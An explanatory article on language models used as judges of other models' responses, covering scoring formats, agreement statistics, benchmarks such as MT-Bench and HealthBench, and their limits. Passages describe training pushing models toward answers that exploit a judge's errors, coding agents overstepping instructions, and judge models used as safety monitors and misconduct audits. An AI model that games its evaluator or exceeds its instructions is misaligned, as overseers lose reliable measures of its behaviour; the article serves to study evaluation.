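# Language models as judges of model responses: how they are used, where they mislead, and whose preferences they miss

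## What a judge model is and how it delivers a verdict

A judge model is a language model that scores, labels or compares responses that other language models wrote. Researchers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". LLM stands for large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text and produces new text a word, or part of a word, at a time. Companies and academics use judges to compare chatbots, pick good examples for training data, and supply a reward signal when they train a model by trial and error. In each case, the judge does the evaluation that people would otherwise do.

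Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the material under evaluation, C is the context around it (instructions, criteria, perhaps an earlier conversation), P is the language model, and E is the resulting evaluation, which may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. Nothing in the expression is specific to judging. The same model can answer questions about cooking and grade answers about cooking, with only the context changed.

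Suppose a user asks, "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" Answer A is "About ten minutes." Answer B is "Lower the egg into boiling water and leave it for ten minutes, then cool it under the tap so the yolk doesn't turn grey. Older eggs peel more easily." Both are right, but B is more useful to a beginner, while A is quicker to read while cooking.

### Graders, overlap metrics and reward models

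The simplest automatic grader is a few lines of code that compare a response with a stored answer. For software, the equivalent is a unit test, which runs the program and checks its output. Such graders take little compute and give the same result every time, but they only work for questions whose answers a rule can check. A script that searches for "ten minutes" passes both egg answers without ranking them, while one that accepts only the exact text "10 minutes" fails both.

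Word-overlap metrics allow more variation in form. BLEU, which came from machine translation research, counts the words and short runs of words that a response shares with a reference text. If the reference is "Boil the egg for ten minutes", then "Boil the egg for two minutes" shares five of its six words but would leave the yolk liquid, while answer A shares only "ten minutes". Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used judge models in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* partly because most of their questions were open-ended and had no reference answer, so neither rules nor word overlap could grade the responses.

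A reward model is much more similar to a judge. As Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, engineers usually build one by attaching a small final layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number. For the egg question, a reward model might return 0.4 for answer A and 1.4 for answer B. The number comes without an explanation, and changing what it measures usually means retraining the model. A judge can still write, so it gives its verdict as text, often with reasons, and a user can change its criteria by editing the prompt.

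Researchers use these names loosely. Lambert classes judges under "generative reward modeling", and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats LLM-as-a-judge as the most common generative reward model. *RightDiff* (2026) reserves "LLM-as-a-judge" for off-the-shelf models that are only prompted, and "generative reward model" for models specially trained to write out a judgment before choosing. The practical difference is that a judge gives its verdict in words, while a reward model outputs only a number.

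### Scoring, comparing and checking

Zheng and colleagues wrote prompts for three formats while building MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions for chatbots. Guides such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teach the same three formats in shorter form.

**Scoring one response.** The judge receives the egg question, one answer, and instructions to assess the answer impartially for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must also write a short explanation, followed by a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets. For answer A, the judge might write that the time is correct but the response omits when to start the clock, and end with 6. A script then extracts the 6 from the brackets and stores it with the question, the answer and the name of the judge. Answer B goes through a separate call and gets, say, an 8. If a winner is needed,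 the script compares the two scores afterwards, because the judge never receives both answers together.

A judge can also compare two responses, which appear in one prompt labeled Assistant A and Assistant B. The judge is told to compare them, ignore their order, their length and the assistants' names, and end with a bracketed letter: A, B, or C for a tie. For example, it might write that both responses give the right time and that B also explains how to cool the egg, then end with B, which the script records as a win for B. Gu and colleagues list variants that forbid ties or split them into "both good" and "both bad".

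The order of the answers may affect the judge's choice, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the answers' positions the second time. They recorded a win only when the same answer won both times, and a tie otherwise. A tie could therefore mean either that the judge rated the answers equal or that its two verdicts conflicted. Another procedure, which takes half as many judgments, is to pick the order at random for each prompt and let any effect of position average out over a large test.

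The number of pairwise comparisons also grows quickly as models are added. Comparing ten models takes 45 verdicts per prompt, one for each pair, whereas scoring them takes only ten. But Zheng and colleagues warn that separate scores may miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

**Checking against a reference answer or a rubric.** A reference answer is a response that the evaluator accepts as correct and places in the judge's prompt. In the grading prompt from *TruthRL* (2025), the judge receives a question, the reference and a model's response, with instructions to treat the reference as always correct. It must return a brief explanation and a score of 1 or 0 in JSON, a text format that programs can read. With "ten minutes" as the reference, answers A and B should both score 1, and B's advice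 about cooling should not affect its score. This is close to exact matching, except that the response doesn't have to use the same wording as the reference. References can also be used with the other formats. For mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues had the judge solve the problem in a separate call, then put that solution into the comparison prompt as the reference.

A rubric replaces the model answer with a list of requirements. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, define it as a scoring instrument made up of criteria and descriptions of levels of performance. A holistic rubric yields one score for everything together, and an analytic rubric yields a verdict on each criterion. Their software sends every criterion to the judge in a call of its own, and the judge returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" with a sentence or two of explanation. An analytic rubric for the egg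 question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a time between nine and twelve minutes | 3 | met | met |
| Makes clear when to start timing | 1 | unmet | met |
| Explains how to keep the yolk from greying | 1 | unmet | met |
| Adds advice the user did not request | −1 | unmet | met |

The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria the response meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. Answer A gets 3/5, or 0.6. Answer B gets (3 + 1 + 1 − 1)/5, or 0.8. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, applies the same kind of weighted sum to pass/fail marks and averages the scores over tasks, so a task with a long rubric counts no more than one with a short rubric.

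The weights matter as much as the verdicts. If whoever wrote this rubric disliked padding enough to set the last weight at −3, answer B would drop to 0.4 and lose, even though the judge's eight verdicts would be the same.

All these formats depend on a script finding the verdict in the judge's text. Gu and colleagues note that "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" mean the same thing but may not both match the script's search pattern. Strict output formats are meant to prevent such misses, and Zheng and colleagues counted replies in the wrong format as errors. Some developers also block any token that would break the format as the judge generates its reply. Others ask a yes-or-no question and record the probability that the model assigns to "Yes", which gives a score between 0 and 1. Lambert notes that it is also common to set the judge's sampling temperature, which controls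 the randomness of its output, to zero so that repeated runs vary less.

### Where the standard comes from

Part of a judge's standard is visible in its prompt, where an evaluator can name the qualities that matter, supply a rubric, or include a few worked examples of good judging. But these instructions rarely settle everything. The MT-Bench prompts, for example, list "helpfulness" and "level of detail" without indicating how much detail would help someone boil an egg, so the rest of the standard has to come from outside the prompt.

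Much of it comes from the judge's general training. Once a language model can produce text, its developers usually train it further on what people like. They collect preference data, in which each record contains a prompt, the response a human rater chose and the response the rater rejected. A reward model learns to predict those choices, and the developers then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher rewards. Lambert describes this sequence as the basic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A general-purpose model trained this way leans towards the kinds of response its raters favoured, and it does so when judging even if the prompt doesn't mention them.

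Developers can also fine-tune a model specifically for judging by training it on examples that pair an instruction and one or more responses with an evaluation. The evaluations may come from people (Li, Jiang and colleagues, *From Generation to Judgment*, 2024), but they often come from a stronger model, whose verdicts the judge learns to reproduce. JudgeLM, for example, was trained on annotations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

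Wherever the standard comes from, it is usually fixed, meaning that the judge applies the same standard to a question no matter who asked it. A beginner who wants B's instructions and an experienced cook who wants A's three words can type the same question, and the judge can't tell them apart because it receives the same text from both. A fixed judge can still use a separate rubric for each question, such as one for eggs and another for tax returns, as long as neither rubric changes with the person asking. It may also give different verdicts on two runs, because its output can be random.

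### From verdicts to strengths and rankings

A pile of wins and losses needs some arithmetic before it can rank anything. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, gives each competitor a strength r and ties the chance of a win to the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The reward model scored the egg answers 0.4 for A and 1.4 for B. The difference rA − rB is −1, so A wins with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, and B with probability 0.73. If the scores were equal, each answer would win with probability 0.5. Adding 5 to both scores would leave the probabilities unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference.

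The competitors can be responses or whole models. In reward modelling they are responses, and each response's strength is the score the reward model gives it. For each record in the preference data, the training penalty is −log P(chosen beats rejected). With the numbers above, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose B and about 1.31 if the rater chose A. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. Each response has a single strength for all raters, so the formula treats a disagreement between two people about the eggs as noise in measuring one underlying quality.

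When the competitors are models, a statistician works backwards from the results to find the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. If model X beats model Y in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap between their strengths is about 1. If Y also leads a third model, Z, by 1, the formula predicts that X beats Z about 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared X with Z.

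A win rate is simpler. It is the share of comparisons that a model wins, usually with a tie counting as half a win. A model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 60%. Some evaluators drop the ties instead, which gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, so two win rates are comparable only if both treat ties the same way. Win rates also depend on the opponent, since it is easier to reach 60% against a weak model than against a strong one.

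Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of competitors that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if human raters rank three models X, Y, Z from best to worst and a judge ranks them X, Z, Y, the rankings agree that X is above both Y and Z but disagree about the order of Y and Z. Tau is therefore (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. Swapping Y and Z lowers tau by the same amount whether the human raters found the two models nearly equal or far apart.

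## How model judging spread and the argument for relying on it

Most early tests of language models had an answer key, so a script could grade the responses. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects, is typical. An open-ended request, such as the MT-Bench prompt "Compose an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii", has no answer key.

Models with similar exam scores can also behave very differently in conversation. Zheng and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B, a model trained only to continue text, and Alpaca-13B, the same model after further training on instructions. They scored 47.0 and 48.1 on MMLU, but GPT-4 gave their MT-Bench answers average grades of 2.61 and 4.53 out of ten.

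Human raters can tell such models apart, but Gu and colleagues describe expert rating as costly, hard to scale and sometimes inconsistent. Zheng and colleagues paid their raters $20 for judging 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. Their six models form 15 pairs, so getting one rating of each pair on all 80 questions would cost $1,200 and take about 34 hours. A seventh model would add $480, and a developer who tests a new version every week would have to pay for new ratings each time.

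### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

In March 2023 the developers of Vicuna, an open chatbot, announced that it had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. In a footnote, they called the evaluation non-scientific. A few months later, many of them published a proper study of using language models as judges.

For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues wrote ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics, coding and role play. Every question has a follow-up. After the Hawaii post, for example, the user asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. GPT-4 judged all the pairs of answers, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, each judged at least 20 questions drawn at random. They cast about 3,000 votes, following almost the same instructions as GPT-4.

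Chatbot Arena provided a less controlled check. On this website, anyone can put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Visitors cast about 30,000 votes in the first month, and the researchers compared GPT-4's verdicts with a random sample of 3,000.

Agreement here means the chance that two randomly chosen judges of the given types reach the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The MT-Bench figures below are for the first question of each conversation.

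| Who is compared | Ties counted (guessing gives 33%) | Ties dropped (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human expert, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% |
| Two human experts, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a visitor, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |

The well-known claim that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time comes from the right-hand column, which leaves out every comparison where either side declared a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. On MT-Bench, this removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and the experts, leaving 859 of 1,343. With ties counted, GPT-4 and an expert agree about two times in three. On both measures, people agree with each other no more often than GPT-4 agrees with them.

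Zheng and colleagues point out that GPT-4's small lead over the human experts comes partly from how agreement is calculated. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is 1/3. If GPT-4 sides with the majority and votes A, it agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is 2/3.

Agreement also depended on how much the models differed in quality. It was about 70% for closely matched pairs and nearly 100% where one model was much stronger. The overall figure therefore depends on the six models tested, which ranged from one with no conversational training to the best chatbot of the time. It would probably have been lower for six closely matched models.

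The researchers acknowledged several limits. They had focused on helpfulness and largely neglected safety, and they had combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict. They found that the position and length of an answer could sway a judge, but they couldn't determine whether judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 also graded mathematics poorly. In a test with ten questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times out of 20. When GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and used its solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3.

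One of their illustrations also shows that a judge can reach a reasonable verdict while missing a mistake in the answer it prefers. A user asks how bond purchases by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, affect daily life. LLaMA-13B repeats itself, while Vicuna-13B gives three clear examples. GPT-4 prefers Vicuna's answer, as most people would, and describes it as accurate. But the answer says the purchases may push up mortgage rates, when they normally push them down.

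Zheng and colleagues recommended using model judging alongside exams such as MMLU. When they trained a small LLaMA model on about 3,000 selected conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. The training had taught the model a style that GPT-4 favoured, but very little new knowledge.

### AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench

Three later benchmarks made the method routine. Stanford researchers released one of them, AlpacaEval, in 2023. It has 805 instructions. The judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, at first OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and later GPT-4 Turbo, and the result is a win rate. Because the reference model is fixed, a new model needs only 805 comparisons, however many models are already on the list. According to the project's documentation, a run cost less than $10. A later version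 corrects for answer length.

The Chatbot Arena team built Arena-Hard in 2024 to approximate the site's human ranking without waiting for votes. The team used a language model to help select 500 demanding prompts from those visitors typed. A judge model compares each new answer with one from an early version of GPT-4.

A group led by the Allen Institute for AI released WildBench the same year. Its 1,024 tasks come from logs of real chatbot conversations and include some prompts that different people want answered differently. The judge receives a checklist for each task, so it doesn't have to work out what a good answer needs. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) places WildBench among several benchmarks that apply structured criteria.

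All three projects used OpenAI models as their main judges, so a company that quoted its AlpacaEval score was partly reporting how well its model's responses matched the preferences of a competitor's model.

### Where judges decide outcomes now

In OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, physicians wrote the grading criteria and a model applies them. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 each. GPT-4.1 marks each criterion as met or unmet, as in the egg rubric above. One full test of one model takes 48,562 of these verdicts, which would take a physician about 800 hours at a minute each.

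To check the judge, OpenAI compared its marks with those of physicians. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.709, close to the agreement between physicians. Macro-F1 averages how well a grader reproduces the "met" labels and how well it reproduces the "unmet" labels; a perfect grader scores 1. *MeditronFO* (2026) ran the same check on another judge, Gemma-4-31B, using 29,511 judgments that physicians had also made. The judge scored 0.698, and the physicians scored 0.672 when each was tested against the others.

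Despite these similar figures, judges are not interchangeable. *MeditronFO* also compared its own grading of one model with OpenAI's published scores for the same model. The gap varied by type of criterion, so no single correction could convert one set of scores into the other. A HealthBench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it.

Developers publish such scores in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench, 1.3 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases built around clinicians' queries, and *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it in detail. Astra scored 64.7 on it, a gain of 4.2 points. OpenAI adjusts both scores for length. It recommends HealthBench Professional because it believes the original is near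 a "noise ceiling", where the remaining differences have little to do with quality. Anthropic also reports results on both benchmarks, so physicians recruited by OpenAI help set the standard for Anthropic's models too.

Judge models are also used to detect misconduct. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, an investigator model plays the user, simulates tool results and puts the model being tested in difficult situations. A separate judge model then scores how the tested model behaved. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions per model, with scores on roughly 30 dimensions of behaviour.

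In September 2026, this audit supplied one of the main findings in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts across the whole alignment assessment. Experts read hundreds of them, and models did most of the reading. Anthropic also gave an older model, Claude Mythos 5, a near-final draft of the assessment and access to internal discussions, then published the model's judgment of whether the draft was fair. Anthropic acknowledges that this arrangement has limits, since outside evaluators rather than these internal tests caught several recent incidents.

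OpenAI used a similar approach on ordinary work. It simulated how Astra would handle more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and labelled the recorded runs for misbehaviour. Astra received about half as many flags for serious problems as its predecessor. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model checks certain commands before they run and blocks any it classes as unsafe.

Product testing mixes human and automated judgment. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample responses, and that their feedback becomes rubrics for measuring new versions. In a review of 3,500 responses, physicians also compared model answers with answers written by other physicians. OpenAI relies on automated monitors for live traffic, which totals billions of health messages a week. The share of responses with a flagged factual problem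 fell by 71% in two months, but this is good evidence of fewer errors only if the monitors miss about the same share of errors as before.

Finally, judges supply rewards for training. Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, describes the method for tasks such as creative writing, where no script can check the answer. The model compares its own candidate answers against a rubric, and the results become the reward. In the egg example, where the two answers scored 0.6 and 0.8 on the rubric, training would make the model more likely to write answers like the second.

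### The argument for substitution

Anyone who uses a judge's scores in place of human ratings relies on an argument that few people write out in full. It has four premises:

1. A strong judge matches human ratings about as often as people match each other.
2. Such agreement shows that the judge measures what the raters measure.
3. The raters stand for the people who will use the models.
4. The judge's remaining errors do not change which model comes out ahead.

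If all four premises hold, a ranking by the judge can replace a ranking by users. Benchmark authors depend on this when they publish a leaderboard, as do developers when they choose which version to release and customers when they pick a model by its score. In their abstract, Zheng and colleagues conclude from the agreement figure that judges are a scalable way to approximate human preferences, but they leave the other premises implicit.

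The claim that model judges agree with human raters has the most direct support. The evidence comes from MT-Bench, HealthBench and MedHELM, a set of 121 medical tasks. *EvidenceAgentBench* reports that on MedHELM, the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely numerical ratings match, was 0.47 between a jury of models and clinicians and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. A perfect match would be 1, so both values are low, and a judge can match human raters on this test while all of them disagree a good deal.

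Agreement between the judge and the raters suggests that they measure the same thing, since on MT-Bench they received nearly the same instructions, and models like GPT-4 were trained on human preferences. The judge's explanations also tend to mention things a person would care about, such as a missing step or a wrong figure. When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had presumably overlooked something that the explanation pointed out, while others may have been swayed by fluent writing. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

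The case for treating the raters as representative depends on who they were. Chatbot Arena's voters were real users asking their own questions. The graduate students who judged MT-Bench were less typical, but the researchers considered them more skilled than average crowdworkers. For health, OpenAI draws on more than 260 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties, but most people who ask ChatGPT about a symptom are not physicians. Location matters too, and *ClinConsensus*, a benchmark for Chinese clinical practice, lists OpenAI's HealthBench as having no coverage of China-specific guidelines.

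The claim that errors leave the winner unchanged has some simple mathematics behind it. Suppose raters would prefer model X to model Y in a share p of comparisons, and the judge reverses the raters' choice with probability e, whichever model they chose. X's win rate under the judge is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e)

With p = 0.6 and e = 0.2, X wins 56% of the time instead of 60%. X's lead is smaller, but given enough comparisons, X stays ahead for any e below one half. A developer who only needs to know which of two versions is better can accept such a judge.

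The result depends on the judge making errors at the same rate whichever model the raters chose. Suppose raters prefer X to Y in only 45% of comparisons, and the judge reverses 5% of their verdicts for X and 30% of their verdicts for Y. X's win rate is then 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.30, or about 59%, so the weaker model wins even though the judge agrees with the raters 81% of the time. A judge whose errors favour one model can therefore pick the wrong winner despite high agreement with raters.

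### When the score becomes a training target

The four premises are easiest to defend when nothing has pushed the model toward answers that the judge scores highly. Training on the judge's scores does push it that way. For each of many prompts, the developer samples several answers, the judge scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

The score can be written as s = q + e, where q is the answer's quality and e is now the size of the judge's error. Training raises s, and the update is the same whether the extra points came from q or from e. When the sampled answers differ a lot in quality, the highest score usually goes to a good one. Once the model has improved and its answers are all about equally good, differences in e more often determine which answer scores highest. A flaw that the judge overrates might appear in 2% of answers at the start of training and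 become common by the end. OpenAI warns that scores on some open-ended benchmarks can rise without any improvement in usability or safety.

The agreement figures then become much less informative, because they describe how a judge performed on answers that training has since replaced. A judge that matched people 85% of the time on the old answers may do much worse on answers selected for high scores from that judge. Checking this requires collecting human ratings again, which is the expense the judge was meant to avoid.

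Developers try to limit the problem by keeping training and testing separate. Anthropic reports that, except where marked, its alignment evaluations do not share tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training. OpenAI built several of Astra's alignment tests after training ended. Separation helps against errors specific to one judge or prompt, but it helps less when the training and test judges learned from similar preference data. Both may then overrate the same answers, in which case the test score will rise along with the reward.

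## What agreement with human raters shows

The argument for replacing human raters with a model judge has two premises. The first is that the judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, which *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes as the standard test of a judge's reliability. The second is that the judge measures what the raters measure. Agreement alone doesn't establish this, because two sets of verdicts can match by chance or because both depend on something other than quality.

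### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement, which many papers call exact match, is the share of items on which the judge and the raters give the same verdict. It can be high for a judge that barely separates good answers from bad ones. Suppose raters label 90 answers out of 100 as good and 10 as bad, while a judge labels nearly everything good:

| | Raters: good | Raters: bad |
|---|---|---|
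| Judge: good | 89 | 9 |
| Judge: bad | 1 | 1 |

Suppose human raters mark 90 of 100 answers good and ten bad. A language model judge could agree with the raters on 90 answers while identifying only one of the ten bad ones. A script that labeled every answer "good" would agree with the raters just as often.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

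κ = (po − pe)/(1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement, and pe is the agreement expected by chance, if the judge and the raters each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. In the example, both would choose "good" with probability 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882 and "bad" with probability 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, so pe is 0.884. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.884)/(1 − 0.884), or about 0.14. If the judge and the raters had each labelled half the answers bad, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial".

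Kappa is hard to interpret when one label is very rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, compared judges with human annotators on several kinds of violation. Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 on improper file reading, but only −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation, despite high raw agreement. For example, if raters found two violations in 100 runs and the judge flagged only one run, different from those two, they would agree on 97 runs but kappa would be −0.01. The low value is fair because the judge missed both violations, but two cases are too few to show whether it is a poor judge or missed them by chance.

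### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) contains the largest comparison of the two measures. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges made by nine companies. The judges were tested on 2,391 comparisons with human votes from MT-Bench, 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from JudgeBench, and 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response from RewardBench, a test for reward models. The table shows seven of the judges, with their ranks among the 21 in brackets.

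| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.832 | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
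| Minimax M2.7 | 0.828 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.803 | 0.392 (20) | 0.271 (21) | 0.679 (19) |

Across all 21 judges, raw agreement on MT-Bench ranged from 0.79 to 0.85 and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. The same judges varied much more on JudgeBench, from 0.27 to 0.88.

Eleven judges moved at least four places between benchmarks. Some of this movement is probably noise, since neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average, while sampling error with 2,391 comparisons is around 0.015 for each judge. But noise can't explain the results for Llama 3.3 70B or the OpenAI models. Llama drops from fifth place on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, where its kappa is less than a third of the leader's. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 score 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench, but 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. The OpenAI models became much better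 at telling right answers from wrong ones, while their agreement with MT-Bench's raters barely changed.

The study covers only English text and a single comparison prompt. Norman and colleagues also switched off or restricted the reasoning that many recent models do before they answer, so that the judges would be comparable. Their figures may therefore understate how well the same models judge in normal use, and stronger models have come out since.

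RewardBench also shows how much kappa depends on response order. The benchmark's standard loading script puts every preferred response first, so the correct label is always "A". If a judge picks A on 95% of the pairs, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.95, which makes kappa zero. Norman and colleagues had predicted values near zero for this reason. After they shuffled the order within each pair, the values ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

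### Why kappa looks so low on MT-Bench

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa is 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. MT-Bench has three labels (A, B and tie), so they put chance agreement at about one third and conclude that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

With po = 0.85 and pe = 0.33, the formula gives a kappa of 0.52/0.67, or about 0.78, rather than 0.48. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 0.71, which would mean that a single label made up roughly four fifths of the verdicts. The paper also states that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when they lower it. Two raters who each use two labels equally often agree by chance 50% of the time, compared with 82% if each uses one of the labels 90% of the time. In *KoAGE* (2026), a benchmark of newly coined Korean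 words, a judge and a human agreed on 81.3% of 150 three-level ratings, and kappa was 0.72, as the formula predicts when chance agreement is near one third.

The paper's definitions and appendices suggest a better explanation. Norman and colleagues compute raw agreement only on comparisons in which the raters named a winner, but they describe kappa as the standard formula and mention no such exclusion. Kappa therefore seems to include ties that raw agreement leaves out.

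The agreement figures for GPT-4 from Zheng and colleagues, with and without ties, make it possible to check this. They convert to these kappas:

| GPT-4 and a human expert | Agreement | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Ties counted | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |

The agreement in the first row and the kappa in the second are 36 points apart and almost exactly match the puzzling pair of numbers. Including ties lowers agreement from 85% to 66%, a loss of 19 points, and correcting for chance removes the other 17. If the correction is made first, it removes 15 points and including ties removes 21. Chance therefore explains a little under half of the gap. The rest arises because the raw figure leaves out the comparisons that raters found too close to call.

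By the same arithmetic, the 2026 judges' average kappa of 0.44 implies that they agreed with the raters on about 63% of all comparisons, compared with 83% when ties are excluded.

JudgeBench has a similar but smaller mismatch. Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement there than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 against 0.956) but lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). Two judges that match nearly all the labels must give nearly the same mix of verdicts, so their chance agreement should be almost equal and kappa should rank them in the same order as raw agreement. Perhaps one figure excludes the judges' own ties and the other counts them as errors.

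A kappa of 0.48 is also hard to interpret without a human figure for comparison. With ties counted, the MT-Bench experts' agreement with each other converts to a kappa of about 0.45, close to GPT-4's 0.49. The first premise therefore still holds on MT-Bench after correcting for chance, but the correction also shows that matching the human level there is not a demanding standard.

### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

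A measure is reliable if it gives the same result each time, and valid if it measures the right thing. A kitchen timer that always rings two minutes early is reliable but not valid.

Norman and colleagues tested reliability by running 17 of the judges three to five times on the same items. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992 out of 1, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.988. But these two judges also had the strongest position bias. When the researchers showed each pair in both orders, the first position's share of wins was 19 points away from an even split for Qwen and 12.5 points away for Gemini Flash. Repeating the same items can't reveal this bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Consistency doesn't track accuracy either. Llama 3.3 70B was slightly more consistent on MT-Bench than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its JudgeBench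 kappa was 0.28, compared with 0.78 for Sonnet.

Another check gives the judge two copies of the same answer, so the only correct verdict is a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) ran this check on two Qwen models with 102 items, under a neutral prompt and a stricter one. Neither model ever preferred one copy to the other. The researchers then paired the same answers with worse ones. Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer 82% of the time under the neutral prompt but only 59% under the strict one, a large difference that the check with identical answers had not revealed.

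A model can judge well on average and still do poorly on one type of item. In a further test with 485 items, a third Qwen model met both of the study's standards overall, but on the 154 items about following precise instructions, it chose the better answer only 58 times under the strict prompt.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily make an estimate more accurate. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judge models with clinicians on 50 responses and found all four more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. Pooling the models' verdicts would make the estimated safety rate steadier but no less optimistic. The two clinicians agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47), so the size of the judges' error depends on which clinician one uses as the reference.

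### Judging correctness

Human votes are a poor test of whether a judge notices errors, since a hurried rater may miss them too. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses questions with checkable answers, taken from existing sets covering college-level knowledge, reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and programming. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept those it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each of the 350 pairs contains a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so style gives a judge little indication of which is right.

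The judge sees each pair in both orders and earns credit if the right answer wins both times, or wins once and ties once. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with one that told it to work out its own answer first. A judge that picked an answer at random and kept it when the order changed would score 50%, which Tan and colleagues describe as random guessing, but one that tossed a coin each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first position would score zero. PandaLM, a model fine-tuned for judging, scored 13%. Its verdicts probably changed with the order more often than they favored the wrong answer.

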